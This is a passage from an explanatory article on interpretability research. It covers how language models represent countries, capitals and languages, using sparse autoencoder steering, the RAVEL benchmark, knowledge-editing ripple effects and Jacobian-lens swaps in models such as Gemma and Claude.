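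The success of the edit depends heavily on its strength. Deng and colleagues amplified each feature by a fraction of the highest activation they had seen for it, and tried fractions up to 1. Changing the country worked 96% of the time at a fraction of 0.10, but only 54% at 0.20 and 22% at 0.25. They chose the best setting on the same questions they used to report scores, so the scores are somewhat optimistic.

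### One feature or many

A component contains multiple features, so these results don't yet show that the model uses a single representation of China for all three relations. The component might contain one feature for China's capital, another for its currency and a third for its language. Replacing the whole component would then change all three answers even though the model stored them separately.

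For another purpose, Deng and colleagues repeated the steering with only the most influential feature for each country and relation. They succeeded in 83% of cases when changing the country, 83% when changing the relation and 75% when changing both, compared with 96%, 93% and 90% for full components. If each switch of country had changed at most two of the three answers, the success rate for changing the country could not have exceeded 67%, so at least about half of the switches must have changed all three. Some of those switches may have succeeded partly because a default answer such as "Euro" happened to be right, but many of the single features probably carry information about the country that several relations use.

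Deng and colleagues take the better results from full components as evidence that the model spreads each concept over many features. That may be so, but full components may also work better because they cover many layers. If an edit changes only one layer, other layers may still hold or restore information about the original country, whereas editing a chain of layers leaves less of it intact. A component could therefore work better even if its features all pointed in much the same direction. Comparing one feature per layer with several features in a single layer would help separate the two explanations.

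Eight of the ten country components begin in the first layer. The China component extends through nearly the whole model, while the Nigeria component is mostly in the early and middle layers. The relation components, which represent capital, currency and language, lie in the last quarter to half of the model, and their features have larger effects in later layers. The early start of the country components is not very surprising, because a feature in the first layer can be little more than a detector for the token "China". The late position of the relation components is consistent with the "get capital" vector in GPT-2 Medium, which came from layer 19 of 24.

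The experiment is small, with 30 combinations of country and relation, and the researchers selected the components partly by hand. They built each relation component from all ten countries, so they did not test any of them on a new country. They got similar results on Gemma 2 9B, with 93% for country, 97% for relation and 92% for both. Some of the weakest cases differed, though. When both parts changed, steering to Russia's currency succeeded only 11% of the time in the larger model, while Japan's rose to 72%. Both models come from the same family, and neither is large by current standards.

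The relations are also all about whole countries. Separating the facts about one city, such as its country and its language, is a harder test for SAE features.

### Looking for parallelograms among features

If a model has separate features for Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern, their directions might form a parallelogram, as word vectors roughly do. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, searched for such patterns in Gemma 2 2B. They computed the difference between every pair of feature directions and clustered similar differences. If every capital differed from its country by the same vector, Vienna − Austria and Bern − Switzerland would be in the same cluster.

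They also looked for trapezoids, in which the two steps point the same way but can differ in length:

Vienna − Austria = k (Bern − Switzerland)

for some positive number k. A parallelogram is the special case in which k = 1.

This search among SAE features found mostly noise. To find out why, Li and colleagues examined the model's hidden states in an early layer, where many SAE features stand for a single token. They used word pairs that Todd and colleagues collected for their work on function vectors. The hidden states also formed poor parallelograms. The differences between the hidden states of paired words varied most along a direction that tracked word length, which is unrelated to capitals.

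An invented example shows how word length can hide a trapezoid or parallelogram. Let the first number stand for being a capital, the second for the nation and the third for the number of letters:

Austria = (0, 1, 7)
Vienna = (2, 1, 6)
Switzerland = (0, 5, 11)
Bern = (2, 5, 4)

Then Vienna − Austria is (2, 0, −1) and Bern − Switzerland is (2, 0, −7), and the cosine similarity between these differences is only 0.68. Without the third number, both differences are (2, 0), and the four words form an exact parallelogram.

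Real hidden states have no labelled column for word length, so the researchers used linear discriminant analysis to find directions in which differences from the same relation agree and differences from different relations do not. When they kept only those directions, the relations formed much tighter groups, and Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern formed a recognisable trapezoid.

The best-known picture from this work shows hidden states, although the paper's title and abstract are about SAE features. The improvement also needs some caution because the method uses the relation labels to choose its directions, and with thousands of dimensions and few word pairs, it may find directions in which the training pairs line up by chance. Li and colleagues support the result with plots and a clustering score rather than accuracy on word pairs left out of the fitting. The Llama 2 experiment by Feucht,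 Wallace and Bau is stronger on this point because they filtered the hidden states with the model's own attention weights, which do not depend on the pairs being tested.

Researchers studying features have since paid more attention to other shapes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) cites research in which the members of a category form the corners of a polytope, a many-sided shape whose geometry reflects how the members are related. Muchane and colleagues built an SAE based on a version of this idea. Each of its general features, such as one for dogs, has its own small dictionary of features for specific cases, such as corgis. A specific feature can be active only if its general feature is, and the hidden state for "corgi" is the sum of a "dog" vector and a vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. This design reconstructed hidden states from Gemma 2 2B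 better than a standard SAE did.

Applied to countries and capitals, this structure may or may not produce parallelograms. Write France = country + f and Italy = country + i, where f and i are what distinguishes each country from the others. In the same way, write Paris = capital + p and Rome = capital + r. Then

Paris − France = (capital − country) + (p − f)
Rome − Italy = (capital − country) + (r − i)

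The two steps are equal only if p − r = f − i, that is, if Paris differs from Rome exactly as France differs from Italy. A model could keep its countries in one group and its capitals in another without arranging both groups in the same way, in which case the four points would not form a parallelogram.

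## Changing a city's country without changing its language

When Deng and colleagues swapped China's component for Nigeria's, they wanted the capital, currency and language to change together. Other researchers have tried to change one fact about a city without changing the rest. Paris is in France and in Europe, it keeps Central European Time, and its people speak French. If the hidden state at "Paris" holds these facts separately, a researcher should be able to change only the country, so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

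### The RAVEL test

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark, *RAVEL*, around this idea. They recorded the country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude of 3,552 cities, and compiled similar sets for Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For their experiments on Llama-2-7b, they kept 800 cities, choosing cities and prompts for which the model was right about 97% of the time.

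To test a guess about which part of the hidden state holds a city's country, a researcher can run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and save the hidden state at "Tokyo". They then run "Paris is in the country of" and, at "Paris", replace only the guessed part with the same part of Tokyo's hidden state. If the answer changes from France to Japan, that part affects the country. Next, they make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak". If the answer is still French, the replacement did not affect the language.

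The *cause* score is the share of questions about the target attribute on which the answer changes to the other city's. The *isolation* score is the share of questions about the remaining attributes on which the answer stays the same, averaged over those attributes. The combined score is

disentanglement = (cause + isolation) / 2

An edit that does nothing gets about 50% on this score, because its cause score is near 0% and its isolation score is near 100%. The isolation score can also be high when an edit fails completely on one attribute. If an edit to the country always changed the language too, but never changed the other four attributes, its isolation score would still be 80%.

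### Searching for the part that holds the country

Huang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the part to replace. One learns a mask over the 4,096 numbers in the hidden state, copying some of them from Tokyo and keeping the rest from Paris. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for directions instead, because the country may be spread over many of those numbers. If the rows of a matrix W are k perpendicular directions of length 1, the edited hidden state is

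h′ = Paris − WᵀW Paris + WᵀW Tokyo

so Paris loses its components along those directions and receives Tokyo's. Training adjusts the directions until the swap produces Tokyo's answer as often as possible.

This training rewards a high cause score but not isolation, so the researchers added multi-task versions of the mask and of DAS that also penalise changes to the other attributes.

The remaining methods don't learn from the effects of swaps. Principal component analysis (PCA) and an SAE find directions without labels, and a linear classifier then picks the ones that best predict the attribute. An adversarial probe searches for directions whose removal stops a linear classifier from predicting the attribute.

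The table gives cause and isolation, in that order, for cities that the researchers left out of training.

| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 45% / 33% | 59% / 36% | 33% / 34% |
| SAE | 15% / 83% | 70% / 40% | 5% / 92% |
| Adversarial probe | 21% / 89% | 56% / 38% | 48% / 45% |
| Mask | 70% / 66% | 71% / 45% | 54% / 43% |
| DAS | 86% / 67% | 84% / 30% | 74% / 36% |
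| Multi-task mask | 68% / 73% | 73% / 59% | 52% / 57% |
| Multi-task DAS | 69% / 92% | 66% / 83% | 52% / 86% |

Ordinary DAS changes the country 84% of the time (cause) but preserves the other facts only 30% of the time (isolation). Multi-task training raises isolation to 83% but lowers cause to 66%. So the country is partly separable from the other facts about a city, but separating it makes the edit less reliable.

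Some pairs of attributes were much harder to separate than others. Even multi-task DAS could not fully separate country from language or latitude from longitude, though it could separate language from continent. All five methods that learn from labels had trouble with the same pairs, which suggests the difficulty comes from Llama rather than from any one method. Changing the directions that DAS found for continent also changed the time zone 62% of the time, which is not very surprising because time zone names such as "Europe/Paris" often include the continent.

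A little geometry shows how a swap can spill over. Suppose it uses a single direction v, and later layers read the language along another direction w. The swap changes the language reading by

(w · v) × (v · (Tokyo − Paris))

which is zero only if v and w are perpendicular or the two cities don't differ along v. Countries and languages go together so often in text that training may give a model little reason to keep their directions perpendicular.

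The directions that multi-task DAS found for language also seem to depend on how the question is worded. When the researchers tested familiar cities with new prompts, the method's cause score for language fell to 20%, while its cause score for country rose slightly to 71%.

Linear probes on an earlier layer gave much more favourable results. They predicted every attribute almost perfectly for familiar cities in new sentences. For new cities, their accuracy was 96% on continents, 78% on countries, 60% on languages and only 18% on latitude, evidently because they had memorised many of the cities.

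For cities, multi-task DAS worked best about halfway through the model. Its isolation score for country rose from about 50% at layer 8 to about 80% at layer 16 of 32. In the first few layers, the directions it found did not generalize to new cities, so its cause score was low.

### Sparse autoencoders on the same test

The SAE in the table hardly changed the language. Its combined score of 48% for language is no better than the score for making no edit. But Huang and colleagues trained it on only 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each type of entity, so this was a weak test of SAEs in general.

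In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) tested four SAEs published by other groups. Using 40 cities with single-token names, they tried to change each city's country without changing its continent, then its continent without changing its country. They used training to select which features to copy, based on how copying them affected the model's answers.

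When the researchers edited the country after layer 1, DAS had a combined score of 94%, the best SAE, from OpenAI, scored 73%, and a mask over the plain hidden state scored 71%. The other three SAEs scored between 43% and 59%. At layer 5, the OpenAI SAE scored slightly lower than the plain mask. Some SAEs damaged the model's knowledge even without a swap. When the researchers put one SAE's unedited reconstruction into layer 1, GPT-2 small could answer only about half of the questions about cities.

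Even the plain mask's 71% may overstate its success. To change the country, the mask copied 89% of the numbers from the other city, and the continent stayed correct in only 46% of cases. Many of those cases could be pairs of cities on the same continent, where copying everything would also leave the continent correct. DAS had enough capacity to learn facts about individual cities, and the same 40 cities appeared in training and testing because Chaudhary and Geiger split the pairs at random.

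Both SAEs and the test have improved since then. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, mostly on Gemma 2 2B. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn general and specific features together, did best on RAVEL, and the original ReLU design did worst. SAEs with more than 400 active features at a time did better than sparser ones. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a tight limit on active features forces several concepts into one feature, which could happen with France and French.

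In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the SAEBench version of RAVEL five times on one Gemma Scope SAE. The combined score averaged 70.6% and the cause score 67.6%, which implies an average isolation score of about 73.6%. The combined score hardly varied between runs, but the cause score had a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points, so isolation must have dropped when cause rose. Chanin calculates that a difference in cause of less than 7.5 points between two SAEs, each tested once, could be noise.

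By that standard, some of the reported progress is real. *AdaptiveK* (2025) describes an SAE that varies the number of active features with the complexity of the text. It reports 60% for cause, about twice the score of other SAEs with similar sparsity, and 65% for isolation. *C²R* (2026) describes a training method that reduces feature splitting but leaves the RAVEL score roughly unchanged, so fixing a known fault in SAEs doesn't automatically make a city's attributes easier to separate.

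Despite this work, SAEs have not clearly outperformed simpler methods. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of locating a concept in a hidden state across several tasks. DAS performed best, and SAE features were no better than the individual numbers in the hidden state.

DAS learns from labelled examples, unlike SAEs, but this difference can't fully explain the gap. The method in *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) also learns without labels. It divides the space of hidden states into regions and describes each state by its region and its position within it. In tests of locating concepts, it did better than large SAEs, beat a supervised mask on five of eight tasks, and was often competitive with DAS.

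### Should the language change too?

Karvonen and colleagues describe a successful edit as one that makes the model place Paris in Japan while keeping French as its language. This combination is unusual but possible. South Tyrol passed from Austria to Italy after the First World War, and most people there still speak German. But a city's country nearly always determines its continent, and a perfect isolation score requires the model to answer both that Paris is in Japan and that it is in Europe, which can't both be true.

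A low isolation score can therefore have two causes. Country and language may share directions in the hidden state at "Paris", so that no edit there can change only one. Or the hidden state may represent them separately, and later layers may derive the language from the country. A person who learned that Paris was in Japan might well make the same inference.

Editing the language as well as the country helps a little to distinguish shared directions from inference in later layers. If later layers infer the language from the country, changing the country should change the language, but changing the language should affect the country less. Huang and colleagues found that editing along the directions DAS learned for either attribute also changed the other. This is weak evidence for shared directions, because DAS training doesn't penalise including unnecessary directions, and a model can also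 infer a country from its language.

High isolation is easier to interpret. After DAS changed a city's country in layer 1 of GPT-2 small, the continent stayed the same in 93% of tests. For these 40 cities, the later layers apparently did not derive the continent from the new country, even though the model's country and continent answers now contradicted each other. This is some evidence that GPT-2 small can recall a city's continent without using its country.

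### When an edit changes the weights

The edits described so far last for a single run of the model, whereas knowledge editing changes the weights, so the model keeps giving the new answer. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, argue that such an edit should also change the facts that follow from it, which they call ripple effects. If an edit moves Rome from Italy to France, the model should also change its answers about which language is spoken in Rome and which country the Colosseum is in. An edit that changed Rome's country but left its language as Italian would do well on RAVEL and badly on their test.

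Cohen and colleagues took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and wrote rules and question templates for 54 relations. They counted only edits that had successfully changed the fact itself, and only follow-up questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. If a model can't answer that people in France speak French, its failure to change Rome's language to French can't be used to judge the edit.

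They tested three editing methods. ROME and MEMIT directly modify weights in the feed-forward layers, and MEND trains a second network to produce the change. The table shows average accuracy on GPT-2 XL for four of their six tests, with examples of each.

| What the follow-up question tests | Example | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that follow by a rule | Prince gains a sibling, who must now have Prince as a sibling | 39.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
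| The edit combined with a fact about the new answer | The language of the country Rome is in | 17.0% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| The edit reached from another subject | The country of the city where the Colosseum stands | 13.6% | 37.7% | 39.1% |
| Facts about the same subject that should not change | The river that runs through Rome | 34.4% | 37.6% | 39.1% |

These edits seldom changed the facts that should have changed, and they often altered facts that should have stayed the same. After the edit, the model got more than 60% of the questions about unchanged facts wrong, though it had answered them correctly before.

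Accuracy was higher in larger models but especially low for well-known subjects. When the researchers used ROME to edit GPT-J, accuracy on facts that follow from the edit by a rule was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects have more facts connected to them, so an edit has more to update. Rome and Paris would count as popular subjects.

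The researchers got the best overall results with a much simpler method, which was to put the new fact in the prompt, beginning with "Imagine that", without changing the weights. For recently added facts, LLaMA with seven billion weights then correctly answered 74.8% of the questions that combined the edit with a fact about the new answer, compared with 47.8% after an edit with ROME. So in many cases LLaMA could draw the inference when the prompt stated the premise. The weight edit probably changed the model's answer to the edited question without changing everything the model uses to answer related questions.

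An edit could change Rome's country without changing its language if the weights store the two facts separately. But then the model's usual wrong answer about the language should be the old one, Italian. Cohen and colleagues looked at 200 failures of the editing method ROME on LLaMA and found the old answer in only 20.5% of them. In 45%, the model avoided answering, for example with "unknown", and in the rest it gave some other wrong or irrelevant answer. The old answer's share is somewhat lower because some facts should stay the same after an edit, and for those the old answer is correct. Even so, many edits must have disturbed related facts without updating them properly, and separate storage alone doesn't explain that.

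Later work has looked for the cause inside the model. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) tests whether edits carry over better to related facts when gradient similarity is higher, meaning that the weight changes that would strengthen each fact are more alike. If the facts about Rome's country and its language had similar gradients, an edit to one would also affect the other. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) argues that ripple effects come mainly from correlations between the model's internal representations. It mostly uses the term for unwanted side effects, whereas Cohen and colleagues used it for changes that should happen.

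More recent editing methods reflect both meanings. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) cites ChainEdit, which uses logical rules to carry an edit to related facts, and CLaRE, which predicts where an edit will spread by measuring how entangled representations are. The two approaches could give different answers for Rome. A rule can require Rome's language to change with its country while its river stays the same, but if the model represents all three facts in overlapping ways, editing the country may also change the river.

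## Replacing France with China inside the model

The RAVEL test and knowledge editing both start with one fact, such as which country Paris is in, and check what else changes. Replacing the country itself tests more directly whether a model's answers about capitals, languages and continents all draw on one representation of France. Deng and colleagues did this in Gemma 2 2B, but their China component contained many features, which may have served different relations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an edit that makes this less likely. The edit uses a single direction for each country at each layer, and the researchers calculated these directions without using any facts about capitals, languages or continents.

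### The Jacobian lens

The directions come from a tool that the researchers call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Like the linear maps of Hernandez and colleagues, it starts from the Jacobian, the table of how the final hidden state responds to small changes in an earlier one. But it averages this table over ordinary text instead of over examples of one relation:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

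Here h(ℓ, t) is the hidden state at token t after layer ℓ, and h(final, t′) is the final hidden state at the same token or a later one. The researchers average over a thousand passages of 128 tokens each, which gives one matrix per layer. They compute these matrices once and then use them on any prompt.

To read a hidden state h, they multiply it by J and then apply the unembedding matrix, as the logit lens does. If u is a word's row in the unembedding matrix, and we ignore the final rescaling, the word's score is

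u · (J h) = (Jᵀu) · h

The vector v = Jᵀu is the word's J-lens vector at that layer. On average over many contexts, a small push in this direction raises the model's tendency to say the word, immediately or later in the text, more than an equal push in any other direction. The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves h unchanged, so v = u.

A Jacobian from a single prompt would combine the model's general tendency to say "France" with effects specific to that prompt. A push towards France might make "Paris" more likely in a question about capitals, or "butter" more likely in a recipe. Few of the thousand passages involve either, so averaging should remove most of these effects. The remaining direction for the word "France" makes the model more likely to mention France.

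### How the swap works

Write F and C for the J-lens vectors of France and China at one layer. The researchers first find the numbers a and b that bring aF + bC as close as possible to the hidden state h. Then they exchange the two numbers:

h′ = h + α [(b − a) F + (a − b) C]

With α = 1, the edit swaps the amounts of France and China in the state. With α = 2, the edit is twice as large. The part of h that neither vector accounts for stays the same.

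Suppose that a hidden state has only four numbers, standing for Europe, France, Germany and China, and that

F = (1, 1, 0, 0)
C = (0, 0, 0, 1)

If the hidden state at "France" is (4, 4, 0, 0), then a is 4 and b is 0, and the swap turns the state into (0, 0, 0, 4). The swap removes Europe along with France, because France's vector in this example includes being European.

### One swap, several different answers

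The researchers applied the same France-to-China swap to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for each question, at every token of the prompt and across a band of middle layers. After the swap, the model gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent.

The question still determined which fact about China the model gave, so the edit didn't simply force out one word. We would expect this if the model uses a shared representation of the country.

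One objection is that words with related meanings may have similar vectors, so China's vector could already contain traces of "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia", and the model could use the question to select among them. The researchers tested this on two-hop questions, where swapping the unstated middle step took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer. If the middle step's vector worked only through traces of the answer, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. The prompts were different, but the result makes the objection less likely to hold for France as well.

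The systematic test used four countries, four months, four animals and four number words, with four questions for each category. Within a category, any of the four subjects can replace any other, which gives 12 swaps per question and 192 in total. A swap succeeded if the right answer for the new subject became the model's most likely next word. Ordinary swaps succeeded in 76 trials (40%), and double-strength swaps in 101 (53%).

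*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the Hugging Face website, treats the 76 successes as meaningful evidence that the model reuses a concept for different questions, but not that the concept fully controls the answer. This is a fair reading of the total, but success rates varied widely by category. According to the trial-by-trial results in the appendix of Anthropic's paper, ordinary swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none of the 48 for number words. The other 34 successes came from 96 trials with months and animals, mostly from those with months.

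Shared answers could inflate the figure for countries a little. If two of the four countries are on the same continent, the continent question has the same answer for both, so swapping them counts as a success even if the swap has no effect. But France and China are on different continents, so this can affect at most six of the 48 trials.

When a swap failed, the model usually still gave the original subject's answer, and the new subject's answer often appeared lower in the ranking. The edit seems to have been in the right direction but too weak, which would explain why doubling its strength helped.

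Another experiment suggests why a weak edit might leave the answer unchanged. The researchers filled the gap in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a mixture of two countries' input vectors, in varying proportions. In early layers, the hidden state changed gradually with the proportions. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it was usually close to the state for one country or the other, and it switched sharply between them as the proportions changed. If the model treats a mixture of France and China the same way, it would still answer for France after a swap that stops short of the switching point. However, this experiment mixed the countries at the input, whereas the swap acts in the middle layers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

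### Changing the country at a single token

Because Anthropic's swap changes every token across many layers, it can't show which of these changes matter. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, made a much smaller edit to Gemma-3-4B-it, an open Google model with 34 layers. Their prompts listed five examples of countries and capitals and ended with a new country, such as France. They changed only the hidden state at that country's token, at one layer at a time:

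h′ = h − (h · d₁) d₁ + s |h · d₁| d₂

Here d₁ and d₂ are the J-lens vectors of the old and new countries, scaled to length 1. The formula removes the old country's component and adds s times as much of the new country's. Zahedi and colleagues set s to 2.

| Edit at the country's token | New country's capital becomes the answer |
|---|---|
| J-lens swap at layer 20 | 73% |
| The same swap with logit-lens directions, at layer 20 | 2% |
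| Change of the same size in a random direction | 0% |
| Copying the whole hidden state from a prompt with the new country | 99% |

The J-lens swap worked best at layer 20. Choosing the layer after seeing the results could have inflated the score, so the researchers also chose the best layer using half of the pairs and tested it on the other half. This changed the result by at most five percentage points.

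The random edit shows that disturbing the hidden state by this amount isn't enough to produce the new capital. The copied state brings in everything the model had computed at the new country's token, so it shows the most that an edit at this one place could achieve. The swap comes fairly close to that limit, although it moves the hidden state by only 1–5% of its length. When the swap failed, the model kept its original answer, as Claude usually did.

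Zahedi and colleagues also tested whether a J-lens vector is simply an instruction to output a word. Adding the logit-lens direction for another capital, such as Tokyo, to the hidden state at the last token made that capital the top answer for at least 90% of items from layer 7. The J-lens direction reached that level only at layer 28. For the same word, the two directions were almost perpendicular at layer 8 (a cosine of 0.06) and became similar only near the top of the model (0.79 at layer 33). So in the middle layers, later computations seem to use the J-lens vector for Japan, which doesn't act as an instruction to output "Japan".

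The only facts about countries in these tests are their capitals, so the tests don't show whether Gemma uses the same direction for languages or continents. They also cover only one prompt format and only questions that the model answers correctly without an edit. A small pilot on Gemma-3-1B gave a similar result for capitals, with the J-lens swap succeeding 90% of the time and the logit-lens swap 23%.

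### The layer where the swap stops working

In Gemma-3-4B-it, changing the country's token had no effect after about layer 21 or 22, even when the researchers copied the whole hidden state. In one prompt about Russia, they replaced the hidden state at "Russia" with the state from the same prompt about Japan. The model answered "Tokyo" when they replaced it at layers up to 21, and "Moscow" when they replaced it from layer 22 onwards.

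Zahedi and colleagues call this point the handoff. By then, attention heads have moved the information needed for the answer from the country's token to later tokens, so replacing the hidden state at "Russia" with one for any other country no longer changes the result.

Because of the handoff, someone who tried the swap only at layer 25 and saw it fail might conclude that Gemma doesn't use this representation of the country, when the model has already used it by that layer. Anthropic's swap is less prone to this problem because it also changes the later tokens.

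### Why countries do better than numbers or antonyms

In Claude, a swap worked best when the original concept's J-lens vector was already prominent, as measured by the cosine similarity between the vector and the unedited hidden state. Countries had the highest similarity and number words the lowest, in line with their success rates. The formula partly explains this pattern, because a is small when a hidden state contains little of the France vector, and exchanging a and b then hardly changes anything.

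The total failure on number words therefore has two possible explanations. Claude may calculate with small numbers without using these representations, or it may use a representation of "four" that the J-lens vector for the word "four" doesn't match, so that the swap edits the wrong direction.

Zahedi and colleagues found a similar gap in Gemma. Their J-lens swap gave the right company for 45% of products, but worked on at most 7% of pairs when the model had to name an antonym or translate an English word into French. Copying the whole hidden state still worked 80–88% of the time on those two tasks, so the information was present at the word's token, but the J-lens vectors didn't capture it.

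From the first layer onwards, the J-lens ranked a country first or second among all words at the country's own token. At layer 4, it ranked the words in the antonym and translation tasks only about 200th at their own tokens. Words with more dictionary senses tended to rank worse. "Flat" has 24 senses in WordNet, a lexical database, and its effect on the rest of a text depends on which one applies. Averaging over many contexts mixes these effects together, whereas "France" means nearly the same thing everywhere.

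Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, derive this preference from the definition of the lens. For a direction v of length 1,

|J v| = size × agreement across tokens × agreement across contexts

The first factor is the average size of the effect that a push along v has on the final hidden states. The other two range from 0 to 1 and measure how consistent the effect is across later tokens and across contexts. If a push moves the output one way in half the contexts and the opposite way in the other half, the effects cancel, and the lens misses the direction however large they are. The topic of a passage tends to have a steady effect across many tokens, while the effect of a word's grammatical type changes quickly. Ostrow and colleagues tested their theory on small artificial models that track hidden states, not on facts about countries.

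The J-lens formula favours whatever part of the representation of France has the same effect in all contexts, so the lens is good at finding a representation that several relations share and likely to miss one that serves only the question about the capital. The swap shows that Claude has a shared representation and that changing it changes Claude's answers. But the swap can't rule out that Claude also stores "the capital of France is Paris" separately.

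The feed-forward parts of Claude's middle layers amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. Anthropic's researchers take this as a sign that many parts of the model read these vectors, which would be further evidence for a shared format. However, the lens favours directions with large effects on the output, so some extra amplification is expected.

Ostrow and colleagues add that an average of many Jacobians may behave differently from any individual Jacobian, and they show large differences in four open models. A word in the J-lens readout is therefore a reason to try an edit on that prompt, but it doesn't guarantee the edit will work.

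The lens also has one vector for each token, so a country whose name takes several tokens has no vector of its own. Anthropic's researchers built a substitute by averaging the hidden states at the end of passages that the name would naturally complete. In tests on two-hop questions, swaps using this substitute worked about as well for long names as for short ones.

### Does the France edit also change Germany?

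All 192 trials in Claude replaced the subject named in the prompt, so they can't show whether the France-to-China swap is specific to France. A researcher could test this by applying the same swap to a question about Germany's capital. If the swap is specific to France, the answer should remain Berlin.

The invented example shows how the edit could also affect other countries. Suppose the hidden state at "Germany" is (4, 0, 4, 0), which contains Europe and Germany but no France. France's vector (1, 1, 0, 0) still overlaps with it because both countries are European, and the closest fit is a = 2. The ordinary swap therefore produces (2, −2, 4, 2), which contains some China but more Germany. Doubling the strength produces (0, −4, 4, 4), which contains as much China as Germany, so the later layers might produce either Berlin or Beijing.

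*JLence*, an informal, unreviewed GitHub project, ran this control on three open models. It rebuilt the method from a description in a post by Nikolenko and applied the France-to-China swap across a band of middle layers.

| Model | Answer about France's continent | Answer about Germany's capital after the same swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Europe (70%) becomes Asia (70%) | Berlin falls from 48% to 0.8% |
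| Qwen2.5-7B | Europe (88%) becomes Asia (90%) | Beijing stays at about 0.5% |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | Europe becomes Asia (96%) | Berlin (58%) gives way to Beijing (72%) |

On the questions about France, the swap worked in all three models, changing the capital, the language and the currency. In Gemma-2-9b-it, for example, the answer changed from Paris (45%) to Beijing (42%) and from French (63%) to Mandarin (64%). This is some evidence that Claude is not the only model that reuses one country representation.

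The Germany control worked only in the 7B model. In Gemma-2-9b-it, the edit made Beijing more likely as the capital of Germany than as the capital of France. *JLence* describes this as an edit from "European country" to China, the kind of overlap shown in the invented example. The results don't follow a simple trend with model size, since the control failed in both the smallest and the largest model. The Gemma model also comes from a different family, and the project edited a different band of layers in it.

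A failed control weakens the claim that the edit replaced France in particular, though the finding that one edit changes several facts still stands. In those two models, the edit may work mostly by adding China's vector, with France's vector only determining how much to add. Adding China's vector in one test and removing France's in another would help separate the two effects.

The project is also a limited test because it reports only one control country and, to save time, averaged some of its Jacobians over small amounts of text, which made the earlier layers noisy. Its results for the two Qwen models match those in Nikolenko's post.

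### Enough to change the answer, but perhaps not necessary

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* lists one-step factual recall among the tasks that a model can do without its J-lens representations. This seems to contradict the France experiment, where swapping a J-lens vector changes the answer to "The capital of France is" even though the prompt requires only one-step recall.

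Most of the conflict disappears once we distinguish sufficiency from necessity. A representation is sufficient to redirect an answer if changing it changes the answer, and necessary if the model fails without it. Suppose Claude's hidden state contains evidence for France in two places, with a strength of 3 in the J-lens vector and 2 elsewhere, and Claude answers about whichever country has the most total evidence.

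| Edit | Evidence for France | Evidence for China | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 + 2 = 5 | 0 | Paris |
| Remove the J-lens part | 2 | 0 | Paris |
| Swap the J-lens part | 2 | 3 | Beijing |
| Swap the other part | 3 | 2 | Paris |

Removing the J-lens part leaves the remaining evidence for France with no competition. A swap also adds evidence for China, which is stronger than the evidence left for France. The J-lens part can therefore change the answer even though the model can answer correctly without it.

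The numbers are invented, but most of what Claude represents about a concept does lie outside the J-lens vectors. The researchers extracted a vector for each concept by asking Claude to talk about it and subtracting the average for a hundred others. A combination of 16 J-lens vectors accounted for only about 6–7% of the variance in a typical concept vector. They then asked Claude to think of an item in a category, such as a country or a sport, and name it. Swapping the small J-lens part for that of another item brought the new item into the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they swapped the much larger remainder.

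The evidence that simple recall survives the removal of J-lens vectors is mixed. The researchers removed the ten most active vectors at every token across a band of layers. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, hardly changed even with the widest band, but MMLU gives the model the right answer among the options. On TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored well below an unedited Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Some TriviaQA questions describe their subject indirectly and may need an extra step, so this result doesn't show that recalling a capital would fail.

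To avoid simply blocking the answer, the researchers also left in place the vector for any word among the ten most likely next tokens in the unedited run. For "the capital of France is", that would include "Paris". If the model has already computed the answer before the edited layers, removing the vector for "France" there may have little effect.

In small open models, *JLence* could not reproduce the selective damage that Anthropic reports. On Gemma-2-9b-it, removing 40 directions based on the J-lens vectors lowered performance on multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, compared with 31.8% for random directions. On tasks that should need no such reasoning, it lowered performance by 17.4%, compared with 42.9% for random directions. This method was cruder than Anthropic's because it removed the same directions from every prompt. On the two Qwen models, *JLence* also tried choosing the directions separately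 for each input, but again found no selective loss of reasoning.

In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers removed only the vector for a concept that a sentence implied without naming. One sentence, for example, described a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. The researchers asked Claude to name either the country described or a different one. Across 63 such items, removing the implied concept's vector in the first third of the band where these vectors carry readable content left Claude's ability to name the concept almost unchanged. Removing it in the last third made Claude less likely to name the concept.

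When Claude had to avoid naming an implied concept, removing that concept's vector in the earlier layers made Claude name it about five times as often. Removing the vector of another concept in the same category had a much smaller effect. In those layers, Claude needed the J-lens vector for France to avoid saying "France", but not to say it.

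## How the answer forms across layers, in one step or two

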